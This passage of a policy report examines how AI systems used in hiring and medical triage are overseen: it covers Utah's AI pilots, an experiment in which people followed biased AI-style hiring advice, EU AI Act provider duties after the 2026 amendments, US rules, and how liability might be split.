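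Utah's limits are also part of a contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for Nolla, but only for the services in the company's written proposal. All the parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company's terms of service cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. A hospital could ask a supplier for the same terms.

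Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that pilots of this kind make human review episodic. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years, and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Nolla did work with the board before launching.

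Agreement between doctors and a system is also weaker evidence that the system's answer is good if the doctors see that answer first. Seeing it may have influenced their judgment.

### People who screen applicants with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much advice can influence a reviewer. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, they saw a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three applicants. Four of the CVs were from similarly well-qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was from an unqualified applicant, included to check that participants were paying attention.

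In the first round, participants received no advice. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw recommendations the researchers had written to imitate an AI system. One set was even-handed, one moderately biased and one completely biased. For the moderately biased set, the researchers either copied or reversed the preferences of the three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's earlier study.

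Someone who picks three of four qualified applicants must take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants took two White applicants.

| Advice | High-paid jobs: AI favoured White applicants | High-paid jobs: people did | Low-paid jobs: AI favoured White applicants | Low-paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
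| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Completely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately against White applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Completely against White applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted a little only when it was completely one-sided, and even then they followed it about 85% to 90% of the time.

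Human participants made every decision, but when the advice for a high-paid job was completely pro-White, they selected 95% of the qualified White applicants and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio was 0.71 with moderately pro-White advice and close to 1 with no advice.

The experiment probably overstates how often a careful recruiter would follow bad advice. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without picking a weaker candidate, and they had to favour one group in every round. The results do not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because a model recommended someone else. The participants were also online volunteers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes. In 15% of rounds they chose the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds.

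But borderline applicants are the people whose outcomes a small bias can change, and real recruiters are often in a hurry too. Hiring experience made no detectable difference to the results.

### What reduced the effect

In the paper's most hopeful finding, participants who took an implicit association test before screening chose Black or Hispanic applicants for high-paid jobs about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. The test is a sorting task that uses reaction times to measure how closely someone links a group with an idea, in this case race with status. Some companies use such tests in bias training.

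This is weak support for bias training as a safeguard. The order of the tasks changed the pattern across high-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. In the comparison with Asian applicants, the pattern changed because people chose those applicants less often for low-paid jobs. The analysis also found no sign that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. The test may have changed which applicants people associated with which jobs without changing how much they relied on the AI's advice.

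Distrust of the AI helped only in some conditions. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed by only 4% on average when the advice was completely biased in the stereotypical direction, but by 49.3% when it ran against the stereotype. People who rated the advice as poor still followed it in some conditions. A reviewer's claim to decide independently is therefore a weak safeguard.

In the first round, without advice, participants chose White and other applicants at similar rates. This suggests a better arrangement, in which a recruiter records a choice before seeing the model's recommendation and gives a reason for any change. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, and recruiters may still follow the recommendation once they see it.

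An employer can test whether its reviewers catch the model's mistakes. It could add deliberately wrong recommendations to a practice batch, such as advice to reject a nurse who plainly meets every requirement, and count how many the reviewers overturn. If they accept most of them, human review is adding delay and formal approval but correcting few errors.

### What monitoring and appeals can catch

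Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would notice, but the organisation has to check each job separately, because combined figures can hide gaps, as they did at pymetrics. Monitoring by race, health or religion also requires data that European law normally restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act, widened the permission to use such data for finding and correcting bias, so that it now covers organisations that use high-risk systems as well as the companies that develop them. The permission does not oblige them to look for bias. They may use the data only where strictly necessary, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

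Appeals catch a different kind of error. If the hospital shows applicants the completed checklist, an applicant can point out that the tool missed their nursing licence. But if a ranking moves an applicant from 20th place to 21st because of their name, they have no way to know it happened, and a successful appeal could only lead to another run through the same ranking. Receiving few complaints about a ranking system is therefore almost no evidence that it is fair. Appeals also come too late in an emergency department, where patients need a simple way to ask a nurse for a second look while they are still waiting.

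### Changing a system's purpose under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers of high-risk systems have the heavier duties. They must keep technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and triage, providers make this assessment themselves, without an outside body.

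Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. Under the amended Article 25 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

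A hospital that turned a note-taking program into a tool for ranking nurses would therefore become responsible for its documentation and assessment. The original company would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would still have to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out this duty and added fines for breaching it, but they kept the original Act's exception for companies that have clearly specified that customers must not change their system into a high-risk one.

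For a general chatbot, it is harder to say who changed what. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose depends on all the company's materials taken together. If they present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, so it is high-risk from the start. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

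| How the maker presents its system | Who is the provider when a hospital uses it to rank nurses | What the maker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for almost anything, with no consistent exclusions | The maker | The provider's full duties |
| Hiring excluded in the terms but promoted in the marketing | The maker | The provider's full duties |
| For taking notes, with no ban on high-risk changes | The hospital | Documents, known failures and access for testing |
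| Hiring and other high-risk changes clearly ruled out everywhere | The hospital | Nothing under this rule |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many makers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment in their marketing, so a short exclusion in the terms may not protect them. But the guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts even when final. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on Article 25, which may clarify whether a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot has "modified" the chatbot's purpose.

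### How the Act treats hiring and triage, and from when

Both of the main uses are on the Act's high-risk list. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a hiring tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, also reads the draft to mean that human involvement is required for high-risk systems and does not exempt a system from the category. This reading fits the Washington experiment, in which the advice largely determined what people chose.

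The draft expressly counts a system as high-risk if it prioritises patients in an emergency department, even when it performs no formal clinical assessment. A chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis could also qualify. Tools that manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls do not qualify, according to Osborne Clarke.

The hospital's CV checklist is a harder case. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. The hospital could argue that copying out a stated licence is preparatory, but that argument would fail if the tool scored anyone.

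Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

Even then, the rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A private employer that buys a screening tool in November 2027 and never updates it could stay exempt indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

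Once the rules apply, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. This requirement would cover a public hospital but not an ordinary private employer.

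### American rules

The United States has no equivalent of Article 25. The closest rules are the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices, which also depend on intended use. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease can be a device, and the maker may need the FDA's permission before selling it. A general chatbot does not usually become a device just because a nurse asks it about a patient.

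Federal law also excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must advise a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. A triage model that prints only "level 3" would probably not meet the last condition, and a model whose explanation professionals don't have time to read might not either.

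Utah's acne system does not fit the exclusion easily, because it works from photographs and, after the first stage, issues prescriptions before a doctor reviews them. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had cleared it before the pilot began. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Utah's agreement with Nolla leaves federal law in place.

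According to *BiasLab*, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias and the results are public. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, so the audit can miss discrimination by age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and an employer can decide that its own tool does neither. Recruiters who ask a chatbot for a second opinion are also unlikely to commission an audit first.

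California has two sets of rules. Employment regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Privacy regulations, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027, give people rights to notice and access, and in some cases the right to opt out, when a business uses automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. The privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer can avoid them by having the output reviewed by a person who understands it and has the power to change the result. The Washington experiment suggests that such a person may still reproduce the model's biases.

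Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that gave both developers and deployers duties to prevent discrimination in consequential decisions. Lawmakers then postponed its start from February to June 2026, so an employer there should check the current text before relying on an older summary.

In practice, most of these rules miss informal use. Ordinary discrimination law applies to a rejection whether or not the recruiter used a chatbot, but an applicant who does not know about the chatbot has no reason to ask for its records, and an employer that never approved it may have none. The simplest remedy is for employers to bar staff from putting applications into any tool without a deployment scope, and to provide an approved tool good enough that staff have little reason to use another.

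### Whether the duty should fall on the model's maker

The model's maker has information that its customers cannot get, including the training data and the versions from before and after post-training. It can run one test on behalf of thousands of employers, and it can change the model. When many employers use similar models, a single correction by the maker could help applicants who would otherwise face the same bias at each of them. A company that advertises its model for recruitment also earns money from that use, so it seems fair for it to bear some of the cost of any resulting harm. American courts are already considering a version of this argument in *Mobley v. Workday*, although Workday sells hiring software, not a general model.

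But the maker does not know what decision its model will be used for. Karvonen and Marks found that the wording of a prompt can create a gap between groups, and only the employer knows what its prompt contains. The employer also chooses the job requirements, the cutoff and what happens to people near it. A maker responsible for every use would probably forbid using its models for hiring and stop helping anyone who did it anyway. Makers of open-weight models could not enforce the ban. Employers would also have less reason to test a system if someone else were liable for it.

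The stronger case is for dividing responsibility according to who can act on it. The employer should be responsible for the decision, the scope and the audit, because nobody else can see them. The model's maker should be responsible for what it promises and for disclosing the failures it knows about.

The European exception wrongly lets a maker that rules out high-risk uses keep quiet about known failures. If a customer ignores that restriction, there is good reason not to treat the maker as the provider. But the maker should still tell the new provider about those failures, because doing so would take little effort and the people the system will be used to judge never agreed to the maker's terms.
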